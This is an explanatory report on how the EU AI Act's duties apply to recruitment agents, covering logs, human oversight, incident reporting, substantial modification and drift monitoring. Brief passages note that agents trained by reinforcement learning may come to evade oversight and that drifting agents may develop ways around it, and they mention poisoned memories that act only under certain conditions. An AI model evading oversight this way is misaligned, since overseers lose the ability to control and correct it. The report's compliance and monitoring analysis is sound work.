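An employer can notice a slow change in its hiring only if it has kept records and assigned someone to compare them. The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, legally requires both for agents that select job applicants. The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, and the main duties for hiring systems start on December 2, 2027.

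### How the Act covers agents without defining them

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models and has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site, that people use "AI agent" for different things, but that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. The rules for models and for systems therefore both apply.

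Nannini and colleagues compare agents with the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition covers "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes agents whether they ask before every action or never ask. It also covers systems that may adapt after deployment, as an agent does when it stores memories, and systems that can influence their environment, as an agent does when it sends an email. The Act doesn't define agents, and the researchers consider this deliberate, because a law that describes what systems do needs fewer updates than one that describes how engineers build them.

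The Act now mentions agents in an annex. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a list of codes for the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The codes identify which technologies a body is competent to assess and create no duties for agents. They will rarely matter in recruitment, because only biometric systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses currently need such a code. The provider of a recruitment agent carries out its own assessment of the agent.

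The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". It has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security, and may develop further strategies if it sees a need.

### When an office assistant becomes a hiring system

The European Commission divides AI systems into four classes: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and all others, which have no obligations. When it proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of systems were in the last class. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejections as high-risk under point 4(a) of that annex.

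A provider can argue that its product poses no significant risk even though it works in a sensitive area. The provider must then document this assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. An agent that only finds free rooms for interviews might qualify, but one that chooses whom to interview almost certainly would not.

A general office assistant that summarises meetings and drafts emails is not normally high-risk, but transparency duties have applied to it since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers must design their systems to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and must mark generated content in a machine-detectable form. For systems already on the market, the marking duty began on December 2.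 The AI Agent Index found no default disclosure for most of its agents in late 2025, so some vendors may have had to change their products for European customers.

Suppose an employer uses the office assistant to rank job applicants. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the relevant rule in Article 25. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The intended purpose is the use the vendor specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the vendor advertises the assistant for ranking applicants, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system. If the vendor never mentioned hiring, the employer probably becomes the provider. The employer then has duties written for software makers, including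 technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, in which a provider demonstrates that its system meets the Act's requirements.

It is unclear how much use it takes to give the assistant a new purpose. An employer that connects the applicant database and writes a standing instruction for ranking CVs has clearly done so. It is harder to say whether a single recruiter who pastes in three CVs has done the same. According to a Commission list on IPEX, an information exchange for parliaments in the EU, guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain are in preparation, and these may settle the question.

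The original vendor has to give the new provider documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Vendors have a strong incentive to include this restriction in their terms. An employer that overlooked it would have all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them.

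### The postponed dates

The July amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Papers and guides from early 2026 usually give the old date. The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final deadline. The adopted law has fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

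The postponement covers only the sections on classification, technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on monitoring after sale and incident reports are in another chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* correctly gives August 2, 2026 as the formal start date for incident reports. However, these reports are required only for high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a recruitment agent high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the agent's provider presumably has nothing to report under Article 73.

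Products already in use get a further concession. If a provider lawfully puts a recruitment agent on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The provider can keep selling the same version to new customers, because only the date when the first unit went on the market counts. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. The concession may not last long for agents whose makers replace models and instructions every few weeks, though this depends on which changes count as significant.

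### Logs and how long to keep them

Once the duties apply, the provider of the recruitment agent and the employer that uses it divide them as follows. The authority in the last column is normally the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

| Duty | Who acts | Record | Who can demand or receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider | Events during the agent's operation | Authority, on a reasoned request |
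| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and employer, each for the logs it controls | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Authority |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs the controls, employer appoints people | Description in the instructions for use | Employer receives it; authority can demand it |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Employer | Notices of risks and incidents | Provider and authority receive them |
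| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Monitoring plan, data and analysis | Authority |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Incident report | Authority receives it |

Under Article 12, the provider must build the agent so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the employer monitor the agent. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For a recruitment agent, the article does not mention prompts, tool calls or credentials. Recording the nine fields that an investigator of the PocketOS deletion would need is therefore one reasonable way to comply, but the Act does not require that list.

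*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. On Tuesday, for example, a technical log could show that the recruiter approved the shortlist, but not whether she had seen the absence record that influenced it. This is a good reason to log what the approver's screen displayed. It is less certain that Article 12 requires this, since the Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" without specifying further.

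Both the provider and the employer must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the agent's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. A company that deletes the content of its logs after 30 days for privacy reasons would therefore need to check whether that content is part of the logs the Act requires it to keep. The provider must also keep its technical documentation for ten years after the agent goes on the market.

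Six months is short for a hiring dispute. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant on January 11, 2028, and she learns in August that her sick leave came up. An employer that kept the log only for the minimum period could have deleted it on July 11. She could argue from the phrase about a suitable period that the employer should have kept the log longer, but it would no longer be available as evidence.

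She cannot demand the log herself under these articles, but she can complain to the authority, which can require the provider to hand over the logs it controls. The employer has to cooperate. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those dealing with discrimination, can request records kept under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or the employer where necessary.

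### What the people in charge must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The employer must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

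The Act requires human oversight that suits the risks, the context and the agent's autonomy. It doesn't require a person to approve every tool call, so a provider could have people approve rejections and spot-check other steps. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which two people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and the law allows exceptions.

A safe stop is harder to define for an agent than for a machine. If somebody halts the recruitment agent after it has sent 20 of 60 rejections, stopping it doesn't undo those 20, and the other 40 applicants may wait weeks for an answer. The provider would have to decide in advance which steps the agent should finish and how the employer finds out where it stopped. Nannini and colleagues also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may come to evade oversight.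 If they did, a stop button inside the agent's own software would be a weak safeguard.

The resulting record mostly describes the design. The instructions for use must explain the oversight measures, but the Act does not expressly require a recruitment agent to log each time a person reviews, overrides or ignores a recommendation. An employer that wants to prove its recruiters exercised oversight will have to log these actions on its own initiative.

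### Monitoring by the employer and the provider

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the employer's duties as deployer. The employer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the agent and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that even proper use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. It must also tell workers and their representatives about the agent before introducing it at the workplace, and tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

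To the extent that the employer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant to the agent's purpose. Under the Act, input data include whatever a system acquires directly, which covers records that an agent looks up during a run. In the recruitment case, the employer decided which parts of the staff database the agent could read, and an absence record is hardly relevant to choosing a payroll manager. The employer may therefore have broken this duty on Tuesday even if the provider's software worked as described.

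The provider has a broader view because it can compare many customers. Standard Intelligence's *Post market monitoring* summarises Article 72 as requiring the provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data from deployers and other sources throughout the agent's lifetime. Under the text reproduced by Springlex, the analysis must also include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. This could cover messages between a recruitment agent and an applicant's own agent.

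The provider's monitoring plan is part of its technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). To give providers more flexibility, the July amendment removed this requirement. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties for hiring systems begin. That leaves little time for a company that has to design its data collection first. The change also makes authorities less likely to receive plans they can easily compare.

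A useful plan for the recruitment agent would track more than errors and complaints. It would also schedule comparisons between runs, which checks on single steps cannot replace. These tests may need health data or other specially protected information. The amended Act allows providers and deployers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and other data would not work. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. An employer could therefore run the test on its own absence records but could not send them to the provider under this exception. The provider would have to supply the test and rely on its customers' results.

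### When an incident becomes reportable

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. In hiring, such breaches matter most. If the agent's use of sick leave data broke EU rules against discrimination, the provider would have to report it even if nobody was physically harmed.

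As soon as the provider has established that the agent caused an incident, or probably did, it reports the incident to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred. The deadlines below are the latest permitted dates for that report.

| Type of incident | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general, including breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
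| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach that affects people across several member states. A faulty instruction that a provider sends to all its customers at once could qualify, and the provider would then have two days to report instead of 15. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

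The employer has to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the employer. The general deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which leaves some doubt about whose knowledge counts. Suppose the employer discovers the problem on February 1 but does not tell the provider until February 10. The report is due by February 16 if the deadline runs from the employer's discovery, or by February 25 if it runs from when the provider was told. A cautious provider would use the earlier date and require prompt notice in its contracts.

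After the report, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This conflicts with the usual practice of correcting an agent's bad instruction within hours. An agent that stays in service may also change its own memory every day. The provider should therefore copy the model version, instructions, tool settings and memory before it repairs anything, and the employer should stop the agent or at least preserve its memory.

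The authority has seven days from notification to take appropriate measures. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies responsible for them. The European Commission announced draft guidance and a reporting template on September 26, 2025, almost two months after the deadline in the Act (*AI Act*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how reports under the Act relate to those under other EU laws.

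Some incident reports go to the AI Office, part of the Commission, instead of a national authority. The amendment gives the Office sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, or belongs to the same group as the model's developer. If Anthropic sold a recruitment agent based on Claude, it would report incidents to the AI Office, while a software company that licensed Claude would report to a national authority. The employer would remain under national supervision in both cases, unless it belonged to the same group. Where the AI Office is responsible, it can order a company to retain data and documents, which could prevent a log from being deleted after six months.

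### Whether the standards will be good enough

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies are writing the technical detail. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that applies one published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In practice, many companies will therefore comply by following the standards.

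According to Nannini and colleagues, the quality management standard had completed its public consultation by January 2026. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity, and logging and oversight were still working drafts. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the last quarter of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote.

Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act's existing requirements apply to agents in principle. The cybersecurity requirement, for instance, has to cover an agent's tool permissions if an attacker could exploit them. The Future Society, a policy organisation whose report they quote, expects that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Both can be true, because the Act can apply to agents even if its standards address them poorly. Nannini and colleagues note that recent classifications of attacks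 on agents appeared too late for the draft cybersecurity standard. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced.

Outsiders can't easily test either view, because most of the drafts were confidential. Nannini and colleagues could not cite the drafts' clauses, so they reasoned from the Act to what a standard ought to contain. That supports their reading of the law but is little evidence of whether the committees will write good standards. The Future Society's concern is more pressing for logs than for stop buttons, because Article 14 already states what the person in charge must be able to do, while Article 12 leaves the contents of a recruitment agent's log almost entirely to others. If the standard required only inputs, outputs and times, a provider could follow it, benefit from the presumption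 of conformity and still be unable to show that an absence record had entered the prompt.

### A trace in several hands

The retention duty is also limited to the logs under each company's own control. The table applies this limit to Tuesday's run, assuming the provider hosts the agent, the employer runs the staff database, and another company developed the model.

| Company | What it holds | Duty to keep it under Articles 19 and 26 |
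|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Tool calls, instructions in force | At least six months for the agent's automatic logs |
| Employer | Recruiter's approval, database log, rejection letter | At least six months for any automatic logs of the agent that it controls |
| Model developer | Prompt and generated ranking, unless it stores nothing | None |

The model developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent, so these articles don't stop it from deleting each prompt immediately under a zero-retention agreement. The employer's database log and rejection letter may also fall outside the retention duty, because the agent's logging function did not generate them. All three companies could follow the retention rules and still leave an investigator without the document that shows what the model read before it ranked the applicants.

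Retention periods can also differ. If the provider deletes its logs after six months and the employer keeps its own for a year, an investigator in the eighth month will find the approval and the letter but not the tool calls that connect them. No article requires any one company to assemble the whole trace, or requires the companies to use a common run number.

The amended Article 25 offers a partial remedy by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act, and the amendment allows fines for breaches of this duty. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms. Suppliers that offer free and open-source tools to the public are exempt, but developers of general-purpose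 models are not. A provider that connects its agent to a free and open-source calendar tool may therefore have no right to any records from the tool's maker.

The provider can close much of the gap without the model developer's help by saving a protected copy of each prompt its harness sends, giving the run a number and attaching that number to every tool call. If the employer hosts the harness, the employer has to do this. The written agreement that Article 25 requires is between the provider and its suppliers, so an employer that wants matching run numbers and retention periods has to negotiate them in its own contract with the provider.

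## Substantial modification: when a changed agent must be assessed again

A provider assesses a recruitment agent before selling it, and the resulting file describes the agent as it was then. Later the provider replaces the model, edits the instructions and adds tools, while the agent stores notes about recruiters and vacancies. The EU AI Act calls some of these changes substantial modifications and requires the provider to assess the agent again after them.

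### What the definition requires

The definition is in Article 3(23) of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* reproduces. A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, logs and human oversight, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

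The definition does not specify who has to make the change, so a change that nobody decided on, such as a growing memory, could count. It also does not require the change to be for the worse. Read literally, it covers an update that halves an agent's error rate, because that update "affects" compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces the concept to EU product safety law, where the test is narrower. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on product rules, a change creates a new product only if it was unforeseen, it altered the hazard or raised the risk, and somebody then supplies the product or puts it into service. An update that only reduced errors would not create a new product under this test.

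The Act's explanatory text sets a lower threshold than the article. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system should count as new when a change "may affect" its compliance, for example a change of operating system or software architecture. If a provider moved its agent to another operating system and found no effect on compliance, it could rely on the article, but an authority could answer that a possible effect is enough under the recital. Recitals guide interpretation and do not override the articles, so the provider probably has the better argument if it kept its test results.

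Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider will never sell the changed version to anyone else. CERRE points out that under the Blue Guide the provider would not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. An employer that makes the modification becomes the provider of the modified agent and must do the assessment.

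### Five changes to the recruitment agent

The same kind of change may or may not be a substantial modification, depending on the case. The table applies a plausible reading of the definition to five kinds of change, though no authority has confirmed this reading.

| Change | Probably routine if | Probably substantial if |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider planned the replacement and the results stay within limits it set | Accuracy or bias moves beyond what the provider assessed |
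| New tool | It does a job the provider already assessed, like a replacement calendar | It gives the agent a new ability, like scoring video interviews |
| Edited instructions | The wording changes and the rankings do not | The agent starts to rank employees for promotion |
| Accumulated memory | The provider tested the memory and limited what it can influence | Stored notes alter who reaches the shortlist |
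| Retraining on use | The provider set limits for the learning in advance and documented them | Performance leaves those limits, or nobody planned any retraining |

CERRE discusses a case very close to the new model version, in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring system and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the system must be assessed again depends on what the vendor anticipated. A plan that mentions only that the model may change should not be enough, because it leaves out the effects of the change. A better plan would name the tests a new version has to pass and the worst result the vendor will accept.

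Providers also test new versions on some customers before releasing them to the rest. CERRE warns that such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, but requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people concerned. A provider that sent every tenth applicant to the new version without telling them would not meet these requirements.

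CERRE's hypothetical example for tools is a retailer whose HR department has a system for screening outside applicants. The department feeds it staff performance and attendance data so that it can also assess promotions, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification because it changes both the purpose and the risks. The retailer would then become the provider, because it made the changes.

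It is harder to decide whether a change to an agent's instructions counts as a substantial modification. In another of CERRE's variants, the HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through an interface that the vendor built for this. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may change. CERRE leaves open whether the system must then be assessed again. If the vendor tested the whole range of settings, it seems fair to treat them all as foreseen. But an agent usually takes its instructions as free text, and a vendor cannot test everything that an employer might type.

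The exception for learning systems in Article 43(4) covers changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. It fits an agent that retrains itself on recent applications. CERRE notes that even routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications can shift performance between demographic groups, and that changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The exception fits a model swap less well, because the new model has learned nothing from use. For a swap, the provider would more naturally rely on having planned the change.

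All of this gives the provider a reason to write the first assessment broadly. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because the scope of that assessment determines who bears the cost of reassessment later. But a provider that wants to cover three model versions, four sets of tools and five sets of instructions has 60 combinations to consider, and an assessment that lists them without testing them would be hard to defend.

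### Adaptation, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues sort changes by how they arise, not by which component they affect. Their term "anticipated adaptive behaviour" covers actions such as choosing a tool from a documented list, looking up documents and using what came earlier in the same session. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour, it is part of the assessed agent. In continuous learning, the agent's weights or decision boundaries change in response to what it encounters in use. This may be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not include a plan for it.

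The hardest category in their account is emergent behavioural drift. An agent may use its tools in ways the provider did not expect, combine them to do work outside its documented purpose, build up a memory that changes how it operates, or develop ways around human oversight. For example, a single note that one recruiter prefers people with five years' experience has little effect, but a few hundred such notes, some drawn from the agent's own earlier shortlists, could amount to a hiring policy that nobody adopted.

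Product law is hard to apply to gradual drift because it assumes that modifications are discrete events. Nannini and colleagues apply the Blue Guide's test to drift and find that no part of it fits, because there is no single modification to examine, the agent may have left the range of behaviour covered by the original risk assessment some time ago, and nobody supplies the product again when the same installation gradually behaves differently. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules. The wording of Article 3(23) helps somewhat because it requires only a change, but the provider still has to notice that change.

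### Whether an agent that drifts can comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. The Act requires effective oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring while the agent is in use. A provider that cannot detect when the agent leaves its assessed behaviour cannot show that it meets any of these requirements, even if the agent behaves well.

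The paper, published in April 2026, describes the requirements as already binding, which is wrong for recruitment agents. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline, they apply to hiring and the other sensitive uses only from December 2, 2027, so no authority can have tested the argument on such an agent yet.

Once the duties apply, the argument is sound but covers less than it first appears to. It is close to true by definition, because "untraceable" already means that the provider cannot show what happened, so its practical importance depends on how many agents it describes. An agent with a fixed model version, fixed instructions and no memory has little room to drift, so a provider can avoid most of the problem by limiting how much the agent can adapt. The problem is much worse for an agent that has unrestricted memory and delegates work to other agents. Nannini and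 colleagues add that almost no validated methods for evaluating multi-agent systems have been published.

They also set a very high standard for traceability. In their view, a provider can meet the conditions only with infrastructure that assigns every proposed action to a level of oversight and records who was notified, what that person decided and why. Such records would be excellent evidence, but the Act requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and oversight that matches its risks and autonomy. A provider that regularly compares well-chosen samples of runs with the original assessment has at least a reasonable case that it can trace drift.

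### Where to draw the line

CERRE wants the Commission's AI Office to give providers criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance: new functions that bring new risks, significantly different performance, or significant effects on qualities such as bias and robustness. Its list of places where changes occur includes the model, the surrounding system with its tools and instructions, safeguards such as filters, and organisational arrangements such as who oversees the agent. Organisational changes are easy to overlook. An employer that hands the review of rejections from three trained recruiters to one temporary assistant has probably weakened the oversight that the provider assumed, even though the software is unchanged.

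CERRE also proposes lists of examples that do and do not count as substantial modifications, modelled on guidance for software in medical devices. It argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the regime, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. CERRE's members include companies that would benefit from such a rule, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although CERRE says the views are the author's own. Because a provider could otherwise replace an entire agent through small updates without a new assessment, the paper suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of updates, none of them substantial alone, has added up to a substantial modification.

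Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, approaches the question through the old philosophical puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. On his account, an AI system at time t₁ is the same system at time t₂ if three things are equal:

F(t₁) = F(t₂), P(t₁) = P(t₂) and L(t₁) = L(t₂)

In Ferrario's criterion, F is what the system is for. P is its trustworthiness profile, the commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy and fairness. L is its trustworthiness level, or how well it meets those commitments at a given time. In his main example, a provider retrains a hospital's triage system every night for about a month during an epidemic, adds fairness rules and changes the explanations the system gives. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed. Unless the provider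 had planned the changes, the system counts as new under this criterion because its profile is different.

This criterion has two weaknesses as a test for regulators. Measured performance varies from one test to the next, so the criterion needs a tolerance. A single level can also hide a decline in one commitment that is offset by a gain in another. If an agent's accuracy score rises from 90 to 98 while its equal treatment score falls from 90 to 82, its average stays at 90. Setting a separate minimum score for each commitment would solve this. Ferrario offers the framework as a way of thinking about audits, not as a validated procedure. He recommends only that providers state intended purposes precisely enough to test and report trustworthiness in a standard form.

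Ferrario's approach has an advantage over CERRE's in dealing with drift. A list of changes is useful when somebody has made a change, whereas Ferrario's comparison is based on the system's current performance, so it works even if nobody has touched the system. He also asks when two systems in use at the same time count as the same, a question the Act leaves largely to other rules. Two employers may buy identical recruitment agents in January and have quite different ones by July because their recruiters left different notes. Test results from one agent would then be of little use in assessing the other.

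The Commission has promised to settle some of this. Its list of planned guidance for 2026, reprinted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June, and a search of the web and the news in early December 2026 found neither a draft nor a final text. The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May deal only with whether a system is high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The consultation on that draft was open until July 23, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

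CERRE stresses that such guidelines would also have to address general office agents, which have no conformity assessment to compare them with. If such an agent can plan and use tools across a company's systems, it might begin comparing job applicants during a larger task, even if nobody had decided to use it for hiring. The rule on changed purposes assumes that a person or company made the change, and CERRE doubts that it suits an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

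### Behaviour that changes without retraining

The Claude Code episode of spring 2026 is the clearest observed case of an agent changing while its model's weights stayed the same. But people made all three changes that led to it, even if they misjudged the effects.

It is harder to show that agents change through what they encounter in use. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath on systems of several language-model agents, which introduces an Agent Stability Index and distinguishes semantic, coordination and behavioural drift. They say it demonstrates that the decline is measurable but nonlinear, and that current monitoring tools are not designed to detect it. They call the study empirical, but they give no figures from it and do not explain whether Rath observed agents in service or simulated them. If the agents were simulated, the results could show what drift would look like under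 certain assumptions, but not how common it is. The index may be useful in a monitoring plan, but it does not yet justify expecting a particular rate of decline.

An agent's results can also change when a system it depends on changes. CERRE describes a hospital where one product estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its product on newer patients, as planned, and its accuracy improves. The alarm system now receives scores on a scale that nobody validated it for, and may perform worse even though its own software has not changed. A recruitment agent that reads scores from an outside testing service has the same weakness.

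### Snapshots, a baseline and a threshold

To tell drift from ordinary variation, a provider needs to know the agent's exact state when it produced each result. Agent state is everything that determines how an agent behaves at a given time: its model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory. Nannini and colleagues recommend versioning this state, just as programmers number the versions of their code. Their minimum has four parts, which would work as follows for the recruitment agent.

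The provider saves a numbered snapshot of the agent's complete state after every deliberate change and, because memory grows by itself, also at fixed intervals, perhaps weekly. Every trace records the number of the latest snapshot. If an applicant complains about a ranking in March, an investigator can load the March state and repeat the request. One repetition proves little, but running the request twenty times each under the January and March states might show a difference.

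The conformity assessment supplies the baseline figures for later comparison. These could include the share of improper rejections, how often the agent opens staff files, how often recruiters overrule it, and the proportion of part-time applicants it invites.

The provider decides in advance how large a departure from the baseline will trigger a review. A provider that chose this threshold after seeing the results would be tempted to set it just high enough to avoid a review.

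A named person then reviews whether the agent changed, whether the assessment had foreseen the change, and whether the change affects compliance or purpose. These are the conditions of Article 3(23). The answers are kept on file even if the reviewer concludes that no action is needed.

Results can cross the threshold even if the agent has not changed. For example, a new vacancy may have attracted different applicants. To tell the difference, the provider can run the agent on the same set of invented applications at every review. If those results stay stable while the results for real applicants shift, the applicants or the outside tools are the more likely cause.

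Replay has limits. When a model's developer withdraws an old version, nobody outside the company can run it again, so the provider should test it thoroughly before the withdrawal date and keep the results. Snapshots of memory also contain personal data. If a former applicant has her data erased, it must be erased from the snapshots too, which leaves the record of the old state slightly incomplete. Regular samples will not catch everything either. A survey of attacks that Nannini and colleagues cite includes poisoned memories that alter an agent's behaviour only under particular conditions, which a test set may never create.

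### How many runs it takes to see a change

Suppose reviewers find improper rejections in 2% of the agent's runs in one quarter and 3.5% in the next. The usual way to judge whether such a rise could be chance is to divide it by its standard error, the typical size of random differences between samples:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and p is the combined rate for both periods, 2.75%. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as a signal, because chance alone produces a difference that large in either direction only about 5% of the time.

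| Runs reviewed in each quarter | Improper rejections | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20, then 35 | 0.73 percentage points | 2.1 |
| 200 | 4, then 7 | 1.64 percentage points | 0.9 |

With 1,000 runs in each quarter, the rise just passes the threshold. With 200, chance could easily produce the same percentages, so the smaller employer has too few runs to tell whether its agent is stable.

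Even samples of 1,000 runs would cross the threshold only slightly more than half the time if the true rate had risen from 2% to 3.5%. To detect such a rise four times out of five, the reviewers would need about 1,900 runs per quarter. Someone has to read every run, because the logs don't record whether a rejection was improper, and at five minutes each this would take nearly 160 hours.

Providers can help small customers by pooling their results. Five employers with 200 runs each have 1,000 between them, and each can report two numbers without sending any applicant's file. The total is meaningful only if the five agents are still similar enough to count as one system, which is Ferrario's question about simultaneous copies. If only one agent has drifted badly, the drift may not show in the total.

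The choice of baseline matters as much as the sample size. Suppose a provider reviews 1,000 runs a month, and the rate of improper rejections rises by 0.3 percentage points a month, from 2% to 3.5% over five months. Comparing each month with the one before gives a z of about 0.4 or 0.5, which nobody would investigate, but comparing the last month with the first gives a z of 2.1. A provider should therefore keep the original assessment as its baseline until a new assessment replaces it. CERRE's periodic check on small updates applies the same logic to deliberate changes.

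Frequent checking also produces more false alarms. Twelve independent checks a year at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years, and a provider that tracks ten measures will have many more. The provider can require a higher z, or respond to a first alarm by drawing another sample before it stops the agent.

### Keeping the records up to date

A change log connects the snapshots to the compliance file. The invented example below covers the recruitment agent's first year. Each percentage is the share of improper rejections in the same 1,000 test runs.

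| Date and version | Change | Planned in the assessment? | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2028, 1.0 | Agent enters service | Baseline | 2% | Assessment complete |
| March 6, 1.1 | Newer model from the same developer | Yes, up to a limit of 3% | 2.2% | Routine update |
| May 15, proposed 1.2 | Instruction to shorten rejection letters | No | Reasons missing from 12 of 50 letters | Not released |
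| July 3, 1.1 | Memory has grown since March | Yes, up to a limit of 3% | 3.5% | Agent paused, March memory restored, past rejections reviewed |
| October 2, proposed 2.0 | Tool that scores video interviews | No | New data and new risks of bias | New conformity assessment before release |

In March, the provider adds the new model and its test results to the technical documentation, and the employer enters the new version and review date in its register of agents. The video tool requires much more. The provider has to revise the risk assessment and the instructions for use, and the employer has to update its data-flow record and tell applicants that it collects recordings. The proposed instruction changes nothing for customers, but the provider should keep its log entry, because an auditor would doubt the tests if the log showed no rejected changes.

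A provider without snapshots could not have written the July entry. It would have seen a worse result from an agent with the same model, tools and instructions as in March. Restoring the old memory fixes the agent but does not undo the decisions it has already made, so someone has to review the rejections and consider whether any of them is a reportable incident.

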